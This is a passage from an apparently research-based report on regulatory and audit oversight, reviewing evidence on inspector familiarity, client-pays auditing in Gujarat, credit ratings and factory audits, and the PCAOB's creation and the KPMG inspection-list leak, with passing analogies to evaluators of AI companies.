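The clearest evidence that contact itself matters comes from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) inspections of medical device factories. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used seven years of records to estimate the risk that a plant would have to recall a product after an inspection. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk was 21 percent higher after the same person's second visit and 57 percent higher after the third. Inspection results also predicted recalls well at first but unreliably once the investigator had experience of the plant.

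*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes data on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. It estimates that rotating investigators would lead to about 100 fewer recalls a year, a fall of 20 percent, for an extra $800,000 in travel. If that is even roughly right, the benefit of rotation is well worth the cost.

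The larger figure needs caution. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. The FDA may also send the same investigator back to a plant because it has problems they already understand. Recalls would then follow repeat visits even if no investigator had softened.

It is also unclear whether familiarity works through friendship. One earlier visit does not create much of a relationship, and an investigator who approved a production line last time may not look at it again. Siemsen suggests that a plant may relax its own standards once its managers know the investigator. Rotation should help in all these cases, but only friendship resembles the process that theories of cultural capture describe.

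Financial auditing offers a larger test, because US law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The data cover 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014, with more than 17,900 yearly audits and 3,852 changes of partner. The paper measures audit quality in several ways, including how far profits depended on accounting adjustments, whether companies had to restate their accounts, and what inspectors found.

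On average, audit quality didn't decline over a partner's five years, and there was little sign that it improved when a new partner took over. The sample was large enough to detect small effects, such as a yearly change in accounting adjustments worth 0.07 percent of a company's assets. The one exception was that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a change of partner. New partners might have been finding their predecessors' errors, but this was one measure among many.

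Over the partners' five years, audit hours fell and fees rose, while quality held steady. The steady quality makes it more likely that the partners became faster than that they became complacent. New partners spend a lot of time getting to know the client, and a partner who already knows the company can do the same audit in fewer hours.

These results weaken the simple claim that familiarity corrupts, but they can't refute it, because the partners had to leave after five years. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the limit may be short enough to prevent a serious decline, but it may equally be unnecessary. Testing this would require observing partners in their tenth or fifteenth year under otherwise similar rules. Audit firms also seem to remove some weak partners early, since restatements and bad inspection findings were more common just before unexplained early departures. The partners who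 reach year five may therefore look better as a group than they would if the weak ones had stayed. Some earlier studies found that audit quality fell with tenure, others that it rose, and others that it rose and then fell. Many of these studies were small or from other countries.

American bank supervision allows an unusually fair comparison between closer and more distant overseers. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, so neither side systematically gets the troubled banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the two sides' ratings of each bank's overall condition. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

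Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgment. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if its state supervisors had been especially lenient compared with the federal ones. These results suggest that state supervisors weren't more lenient just because they knew their banks better.

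In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2012) said that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. A year later they reported no support for corruption, including revolving doors, as the reason. They pointed instead to a shortage of money and skilled staff and to concern for the local economy, and found that state supervisors were especially soft when local conditions were bad. A supervisor who spares a bank because unemployment is high may be making a mistake, but he may be trying to help local people. The study also compares two kinds of office, not the early and late years of one supervisor, so it shows that a closer overseer can be too lenient but not that anyone became more lenient over time.

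### Living beside the plant

If contact with the people they oversee softens overseers, it should soften the resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator. They work at a single power plant every day, much as a few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. They also live in the communities around the plants (Hanson 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*), where their neighbours may well be plant employees.

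The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the NRC's programme of stationing inspectors at nuclear plants to a trial that began in 1974. The first twenty inspectors started in 1978, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the NRC expanded the programme quickly, reaching every operating plant by 1981. In 1980, Congress worried that frequent contact with plant staff would make the inspectors less objective. According to NRC (1999), the agency responded by limiting how long an inspector could stay at a site, tightening the code of conduct, having regional supervisors keep in close touch with inspectors, and putting at least two inspectors at every operating site. An early NRC document described having a colleague on site as the best protection against losing objectivity.

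The limit on postings was originally five years, and the NRC had trouble with it from the start. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that a move would cost an inspector $7,700 on average beyond what the government paid. The NRC had not yet forced anyone to move, for fear that many would resign. The GAO thought there were better ways to keep inspectors objective. A staff review found that inspectors had become less experienced on average and that departures had risen in each of the previous four years (NRC, 1997). In 1998 the NRC raised the limit to seven years, citing the "realities of the budget situation" (NRC, 1998). According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the commissioners raised it to ten in September 2025 because posts were hard to fill.

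Before the latest change, NRC staff looked at what other agencies did. NRC's *Benchmarking* reports that most of the Energy Department's representatives at nuclear sites stay at one facility their whole careers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has ten resident inspectors, abolished its limit in 2022. The staff concluded that no other agency was concerned about objectivity.

The managers' lack of concern is weak evidence that inspectors have not softened, because managers of an inspectorate that had gone soft might be unconcerned too. The staff compared pay, recruitment and lengths of posting, but did not compare inspectors' findings in their second year with those in their seventh. The NRC could probably make that comparison. It had 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations, and other inspectors from its regional offices and headquarters examine the same plants.

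The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". It was rated red, the worst rating, in 2025, and the NRC blames the government shutdown. A shutdown can keep inspectors from gaining experience at other plants, but it is hard to see how it could make them less objective. The measure seems to track a precaution against softening rather than softening itself. After more than forty years of argument about how long an inspector should be allowed to stay at one plant, it remains unclear whether a limit of five, seven or ten years makes any difference to what the inspector reports.

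### Japan before Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had become captives of the power companies they were supposed to oversee.

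The commission had much better evidence than a run of lenient decisions. It found that the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the risk, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told power companies they need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO fought new rules through the industry's federation because it feared they would interrupt the operation of its plants and help people who sued it.

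This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The known danger is a benchmark for what the public needed, and the company acted deliberately by campaigning against new rules. The request for a justification also resembles the soft capture that Agrell and Gautier describe, since the regulator left the companies to supply the reasoning.

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency is weak evidence that regulators soften with age, because it dated only from 2001 and the government had placed it inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Stigler's account of agencies that suit the industry from the start fits this case better than Bernstein's account of agencies that soften over time.

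### Reading leniency from results

A falling number of violations can mean that an inspector has become more lenient or that the plant has improved. Ball makes this point in Today's Medical Developments and says his team used recalls because they are harder to manipulate. Other researchers used later citations, corrections by a separate ratings team, or bank failures. Later checks like these can show that an overseer was too lenient.

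It is harder to show why overseers become lenient. Agarwal and colleagues kept their finding that state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones but changed their explanation for it. Statistical patterns also rarely show whether the firms did anything to cause the leniency. In the patent study, for example, the law firms may have done nothing except hire people who understood patents.

A good test of drift would also follow the same overseers for many years, assign them to sites without regard to the sites' condition, and check their findings against something they don't control. The patent office assigns work almost at random, but the examiners who join law firms leave early. The FDA data include repeat visits, but the agency may have considered a site's condition when it sent the same person back. Audit partners have to leave a client after five years, which limits how long a study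 can follow them there.

Most people hear about capture through scandals, which are a poor sample. Inquiries usually begin after a disaster, when investigators read the friendly messages between a regulator and a firm. Hardly anyone reads the messages at agencies that had no disaster, so nobody knows how unusual such messages are. Capture that does slow or scattered harm, such as slightly higher prices for everyone, may never produce a scandal.

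Scandals can also make age look like a cause when it isn't. If a country has 90 old agencies and 10 new ones, and each has a 10 percent chance of a scandal in the next decade, the expected result is nine scandals at old agencies and one at a new agency. Anyone who studied only the scandals would probably conclude that agencies get worse with age.

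## What happens when the inspected party picks and pays the inspector?

An inspector who depends on the inspected party for the next fee has a reason to be lenient from the first day, even without years of friendly contact. Much private inspection uses this arrangement, which is called client-pays. Companies hire their accountants, factories often pay for their own safety audits, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. The evidence on client-pays is better than the evidence on drift, partly because researchers in India changed who chose and paid the inspectors of several hundred polluting plants and observed the results.

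### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the air and wastewater. The firm's report goes to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

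The High Court of Gujarat, which created the audit scheme, foresaw the conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, hardly anyone trusted the audits, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking them all. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the regulator didn't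 follow them up.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this market for some plants. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to these audits. Of these, 233 chosen at random came under new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the one it was given. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then did back-checks, in which they independently repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and always without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the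 auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that were still hiring their own auditors. The legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit 73 percent of the time, compared with only 19 percent for the back-checks. The auditors reported 7 percent of the plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent over it.

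The clustering alone would not have proved that the auditors were lying. Plants might clean up only as much as the law requires, or a friendly regulator might have set the limit just above what they already emitted. In either case the back-checks would also have clustered just below the limit, but they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor inventing numbers had no reason to pay for a measurement showing that a plant was very clean, since any figure just under the limit would do.

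Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary market overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new rules cut this by about 80 percent, to around 5 points. Some false reporting continued, with 39 percent of particulate readings still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones, and screening auditors for character would probably have achieved much less.

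Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, almost entirely because their wastewater was cleaner. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. The average at those plants was 191 and the limit was 30, so a plant could improve substantially and still break the law, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

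Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant's reading was above the limit but less than 1.5 times it, and in more than 70 percent where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution only at plants that had reason to fear the regulator's response.

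### Four changes at once

The experiment tested random assignment, the pooled fee, back-checks and pay for accuracy as a package because there were too few plants to test them separately, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of these measures would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money. Back-checks help less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency wins auditors work. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

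There is some evidence on the separate effect of pay for accuracy, because it began a year after the other new rules. When it started, pollution readings from auditors under those rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that pay for accuracy made reports more honest, but something else could also have changed that winter. The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker. When back-checks were extended to plants in the ordinary market, auditors who had just had one of those plants back-checked began to report more accurately at the others.

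A regulator that copies only the cheapest part of the package may therefore not get the same result. The experiment also doesn't show how a permanent scheme would be funded, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. It lasted only two years, which may be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the rules, such as colluding with the people who do the back-checks.

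### How much a dishonest auditor must stand to lose

Back-checks don't have to cover every report, but the fewer they cover, the more an auditor must lose when one exposes him. Suppose an auditor gains 100 by shading a report, meaning that he makes the plant look cleaner than it is, and keeps the 100 whatever happens. If the regulator re-measures one report in five, honesty pays better only when

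loss on being caught > gain from shading / chance of being caught = 100 / 0.2 = 500

If the regulator re-measures one report in twenty, the loss must exceed 2,000. If back-checks detect only half of the shaded reports they cover, the necessary loss rises from 500 to 1,000. Pollution varies from day to day, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied. Duflo and colleagues therefore scored auditors on their average error over many readings and nine pollutants.

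Losing a certificate deters auditors less than it seems to, because they can lose it only once. In Gujarat, an audit team may take on 15 plants a year. If it falsifies all 15 reports, it gains 1,500. If the regulator re-measures one report in five, it has a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false report. To deter the team, the certificate must be worth more than about 1,550 to it, three times the value needed to deter a single false report. A team that already expects to lose its certificate has no reason to be honest about the remaining plants, unless each false report carries a separate penalty.

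When the client picks and pays the auditor, honest reporting is harder to sustain, because an auditor who shades a report also gains the future business that leniency attracts. Random assignment removes most of that gain. A generous fee can also help by giving auditors a profitable job to lose, but this probably mattered little in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues estimate that under the new rules, an auditor who had previously measured nothing received 21,000 rupees more per audit but spent 26,000 more on the work.

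### Credit ratings

Gujarat's auditors were small firms with little reputation to protect, so a defender of client-pays might expect large, famous firms to do better. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, have little to sell except their reputation. For decades they sold ratings to investors, but then photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. In the 1970s, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, the agencies began charging the issuers (the companies and banks that sell the debt) instead.

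Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did, so for a time the two agencies rated the same bonds while different people paid them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating, which a general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain.

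Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default after they started charging issuers, relative to agencies that investors paid. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. This is the best evidence for client-pays, but it doesn't rule out favouritism, because an agency with more money to spend on analysis could become more accurate overall and still rate its most valuable customers too generously. Kempf's results for Moody's analysts suggest a similar mix.

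Legislators and regulators had long called for more competition among credit rating agencies, and it increased when Fitch grew into a serious third rival. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from Moody's and S&P then went up, matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely, and became worse at predicting default. Other things were changing too, so Fitch's growth may not explain the whole effect. But the issuers who pay for ratings want high ones, and competition pushes agencies to provide them. Car inspections seem to work similarly. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews several studies in which drivers who could choose their inspector favoured lenient ones and tended not to return to a testing station that had failed their car.

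The worst failures came before the 2008 financial crisis, in ratings of complex securities built from mortgages and other loans. Brookings points out that a handful of banks supplied almost all of these securities, so an agency that lost one client lost a lot of income. Ordinary corporate bonds came from many issuers, none with much power over an agency, and their ratings did not have the same problems. In an email that Senator Al Franken read out in Congress, an S&P official wrote about adjusting the rating criteria for one kind of security "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals" (Franken (2013), in *Credit Rating Agencies*). When the Justice Department sued S&P, the company cited an earlier ruling that its public claims of independence were "mere puffery", which no reasonable investor would rely on, but the judge let the case go ahead. S&P and Moody's later settled with the government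 over inflated mortgage ratings, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025).

### The board that never assigned a rating

In 2010, Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, had already proposed a remedy that resembles random assignment in Gujarat. A board made up mostly of investors would have chosen which agency gave each complex security its first rating. Hamilton (2011) explains that the board could have matched difficult securities to agencies with the right expertise and that an agency could have declined the work. The board was barred only from considering which agency the issuer preferred. Over time, the board would have given more work to agencies with better records.

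The Senate passed the proposal with votes from both parties, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, weakened it by telling the SEC to study the idea first. Brookings reads the law as requiring the board unless the SEC recommended something else, whereas Franken said that it let the SEC decide how to act. In December 2012 the SEC's staff published a study of the advantages and drawbacks of several options, but they chose none and suggested a round-table discussion. At that meeting, in May 2013, an S&P representative warned that government assignment could create uncertainty and slow down markets. About six years after the law passed, Brookings reported that the SEC had taken no further action. The House Financial Services Committee (2021) complained that the SEC had curtailed some of the law's rating reforms and that others had never come into force.

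The board was never set up, because Congress had left the decision to a regulator that could keep studying it while the firms with the most to lose kept objecting. No one showed that the board would fail, but some of the difficulties were real. Somebody would have had to judge which agencies were competent and set their fees, and a poor choice would have affected the whole market.

One alternative was to make issuers share their data so that other agencies could publish unpaid ratings as a check on the paid ones. By the time of the SEC's study, this had produced only one or two ratings. Troy Paredes, an SEC commissioner, said that a harsh unsolicited rating might not be the best way to win business from issuers. Making investors pay again can also bias ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which people who rated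 companies for investors adjusted their ratings to suit the client's position. The bias was smaller where the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating.

### Factory inspections

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits. Private auditors had certified the factory's working conditions a few weeks earlier. Brands that buy from such factories rely on private auditors to check for child labour, unpaid wages and blocked exits, and the factory sometimes pays for the audit.

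*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Audits of the same factory were compared, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations than when the buyer paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5.

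This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, likely in part because the factories usually paid without choosing the auditor. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and they would read the results, so a lenient auditor risked annoying the brand that had arranged the audit. If that is right, choosing the inspector does more damage than paying for the inspection. The study doesn't prove this, because the payer wasn't assigned at random and nobody re-inspected the factories to check the audits. However, when Short and colleagues asked how buyers decided who should pay, they were told that a factory's record didn't influence the decision.

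In the same study, audit teams found 4 percent fewer violations when one of their members had inspected the factory before, even after allowing for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. Teams with longer-serving members recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, a larger difference than the effect of who paid. All-male teams found fewer violations than all-female or mixed ones. An auditing company can therefore do a lot to improve its inspections without changing who pays, by training its staff and sending experienced people to factories they haven't inspected before.

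### The case for letting clients choose

The client-pays system has survived partly because it costs the public little. The polluter pays for the audit, and competition keeps the price down. In Gujarat, however, the price was low because auditors weren't doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative and the estimates rest on strong assumptions. Saving public money is also a reason to make polluters pay, but not to let them choose the auditor. A regulator could charge every plant a fee, pool the money and choose the auditors itself. Raji and colleagues also favour a central fund or a regulator's choice of auditor for AI systems. After the Enron scandal, by contrast, the United States let companies continue to hire and pay their financial auditors but created a new body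 to inspect the auditors' work.

Expertise is a better argument for letting the client choose. A client knows its own business and can look for an auditor who understands it, and an auditor who stays for several years doesn't have to relearn it. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client's books. But an assigning body can also consider expertise, as the Franken-Wicker board would have done, and the client's knowledge helps in choosing an auditor only if the client wants an accurate report.

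The argument that assignment slows things down is hard to test. Plants under Gujarat's new rules filed their audits about as often as other plants (70 percent in both years, against 74 percent and then 64 percent). This suggests that assignment didn't delay audits, but a yearly pollution audit is far less urgent than a bond sale that has to go ahead while interest rates are favourable. S&P stood to lose business when it warned of slower markets, so its warning should be treated with caution, though it may still be right. Brookings recommends random assignment only for complex securities, where a few large issuers can punish an honest agency, and would let issuers of ordinary bonds choose their own agency.

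## What happened when financial auditors got an auditor of their own?

Companies in the United States still pay the firms that audit them, so investors need someone else to check the auditors. For 25 years the accounting firms checked one another, under a small board that they paid for. In 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has its own inspectors to check the firms.

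### Firms that reviewed one another

In the 1970s, after a run of audit failures, a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether the government should regulate accountants. The profession offered to regulate itself instead. In 1977 its trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a section for firms with listed clients. Every three years, another accounting firm reviewed each member's quality controls, meaning the policies and internal checks that keep its audits up to standard. A five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by the member firms' dues, oversaw these peer reviews.

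According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the member firms audited some 17,000 public companies, and the board's staff looked at papers from all 368 peer reviews in the 2000–2001 cycle. Companies seem to have taken the results seriously. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that accounting firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones.

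But the reviewers normally left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, although those were the audits most likely to have gone wrong. A separate committee looked into the lawsuits. It could not compel anyone to testify, did not meet the people who had done the disputed audit, and only occasionally saw their working papers. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client, but the profession's peer review committee refused. There were also only five very large firms, so a firm that criticised a rival might later be reviewed by that rival.

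In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on auditor independence. The firm received a clean peer review report that same year. Some of the breaches were probably trivial, and a clean report provided only reasonable assurance, but the result still suggests that the review was very hard to fail.

The SEC had already asked the board to check whether other firms were breaking the independence rules. The work stopped in May 2000, when the AICPA's section refused to pay for it. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, called this the worst incident in his 17 years on the board. The five largest firms then agreed to a narrower set of reviews, but by January 2002 they still had not handed over documents the board had requested the previous July. The expert panel had also wanted the board to set its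 own budget, but the charter the board finally negotiated in 2001 capped it at $5.2 million, as GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) points out.

This is better evidence of deliberate industry action than most accusations of capture offer. However, the firms had not won over the board's members, who wanted to investigate. The firms stopped them by withholding money and documents. An industry that controls an overseer's budget may therefore be able to block investigations without changing the overseer's mind.

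On January 17, 2002, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt announced a plan for a new regulator, after private talks with the AICPA and the largest firms. The Public Oversight Board had asked to take part in the talks, and the AICPA's president had assured the board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, that it would have a say, but it heard about the plan a few hours before the press conference. Three days later its members voted unanimously to disband. Bowsher (2002) told Pitt that they "had no other recourse". The board compared itself to an auditor who resigns because he can no longer do the job. That July, the SEC wrote in the Federal Register (2002) that the board's "ineffectiveness" was one of the reasons for reform.

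### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Peer review had meanwhile failed its most important test. In late 2001 Deloitte had nearly finished reviewing Arthur Andersen when Enron, an energy company and one of Andersen's largest clients, announced that it would restate four years of accounts. Deloitte extended its review to other audits by Andersen's Houston office, and the Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the whole review. But investors had begun to sue, so under the rules Deloitte did not examine the Enron audits themselves. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, and the board's staff agreed with it.

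U.S. Senate investigators described what the review had missed. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had more to lose than its audit fee if it upset Enron. It had also helped design some of the deals it then audited. In the "Raptor" deals, Enron set up companies that were supposed to compensate it when its investments lost value, but they had little to pay with except Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. In one year it used them to conceal losses of almost $1 billion. Andersen had doubts about Enron's accounting but did not share them with Enron's directors. In March 2001, at Enron's request, it removed a senior partner from his oversight role on the audit.

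Enron went bankrupt that December. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and its clients left. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the jury instructions had not required proof that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then, only about 200 of Andersen's 28,000 American employees remained, according to Greenhouse's *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*. Congress had already passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, in July 2002, after another huge accounting fraud, this time at the telephone company WorldCom.

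### How the new board works

The Act took control of the funding away from the accounting firms. A levy on public companies and brokers provides most of the PCAOB's funding, and no more than two of its five members may be certified accountants. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). That is about 70 times the old board's cap, without adjusting for inflation.

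The board's own staff carry out the inspections. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures*, they visit a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. They choose some audits that look risky and others at random, then read the auditors' working papers on the most difficult parts. In 2024 they reviewed parts of 803 public-company audits at 171 firms, including 221 audits by firms outside the United States, according to *In the Arena*, a speech by a PCAOB board member.

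Choosing audits this way helps inspectors find faults but makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a firm does 50 risky audits, 40 percent of them deficient, and 950 ordinary ones, 10 percent of them deficient. Its true deficiency rate is 11.5 percent. If inspectors look at 40 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones, they should find about 17 deficient audits out of 50, or 34 percent. If they look at 20 risky and 30 ordinary ones the next year, they should find about 11, or 22 percent, and the firm will appear to have improved even though its work is the same.

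The public part of an inspection report describes deficiencies in particular audits without naming the clients. Under *15 USC 7214*, criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, but a company choosing an auditor may never learn about a weakness that affected all of the firm's audits for years.

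The board can also fine accountants, bar them from auditing public companies, or cancel a firm's registration. These cases normally stay confidential until the board finishes them, so a firm can keep signing audits without investors knowing about the charges.

The SEC supervises the PCAOB. It appoints the members, approves the budget and rules, and hears appeals against penalties. In its final months, the Public Oversight Board had recommended that the heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury choose the new regulator's first chair and then, together with the chair, the other members. Only a two-thirds vote of the regulator's own board could have removed a member. Congress gave members weaker protection by letting the SEC dismiss them for good cause, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the good-cause requirement. The accounting firms can no longer cut off their overseer's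 funding, but the SEC can cut its budget and replace its members at will.

### Do inspections improve audits?

The best evidence comes from foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. Their auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's for many years, did not let the board inspect auditors on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors that the board could inspect with auditors that it could not. The two groups' work looked similar before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and allowed less manipulation of profits.

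The similar starting point makes it less likely that the auditors in cooperative countries were already better. But countries did not choose at random whether to admit the inspectors, and other things could have changed there at the same time. The additional warnings were also not necessarily an improvement, because inspectors mostly look for auditors who did too little, and a nervous auditor might protect himself by warning about healthy companies. The fall in profit manipulation is harder to explain by this kind of caution.

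Investors also seem to trust the accounts more. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses the fact that the inspection regime reached different companies at different times. After the regime reached a company, its share price responded more strongly to unexpected profits, as one would expect if investors considered the figures more reliable.

Some of the improvement may have come from bad auditors leaving. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had been worse on average than the ones that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor. The PCAOB was partly responsible for this, but the Act also changed many other things.

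Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that companies did not appear to use the PCAOB's reports when choosing an auditor, although they had reacted to the old peer reviews. They concluded that the public knew less about the quality of audit firms than before, because peer reviewers had published an overall opinion and their criticisms of a firm's controls, while the PCAOB gives no overall grade and keeps most such criticisms secret. This does not contradict Lamoreaux's results, since inspections could make auditors more careful while giving clients little information about which auditor is best.

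### How KPMG got the inspection lists

Inspections work partly because a firm does not know which audits the inspectors will choose. A firm that does 1,000 audits and expects 50 inspections has to be careful with all 1,000, but only with those 50 if it gets the list in advance.

For three years in a row, KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect. After poor inspection results, the firm hired Brian Sweet in 2015, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. He took confidential files with him and told his new superiors which audits the board planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, passed him information and then joined KPMG herself. Jeffrey Wada, another inspector, stayed at the board but hoped for a job at KPMG, and leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017.

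The 2016 list was especially useful to KPMG because it arrived after the firm had signed off on several bank audits but while it could still add to the files. Senior partners had staff review those audits and fix weak points before the inspectors saw them. If nobody had noticed this, KPMG's better results might have looked like proof that inspections were working.

KPMG, rather than the board, uncovered the leak. In early 2017 a KPMG partner who had received a tip about an upcoming inspection reported it within the firm, which then told the authorities and dismissed several people, including its head of audit. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over the leak and over cheating by its auditors on internal training exams. That year a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, one of KPMG's most senior audit partners, of wire fraud. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day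 in prison and Wada to nine months. Holder and Sweet pleaded guilty. Holder got eight months, and Sweet testified for the prosecution.

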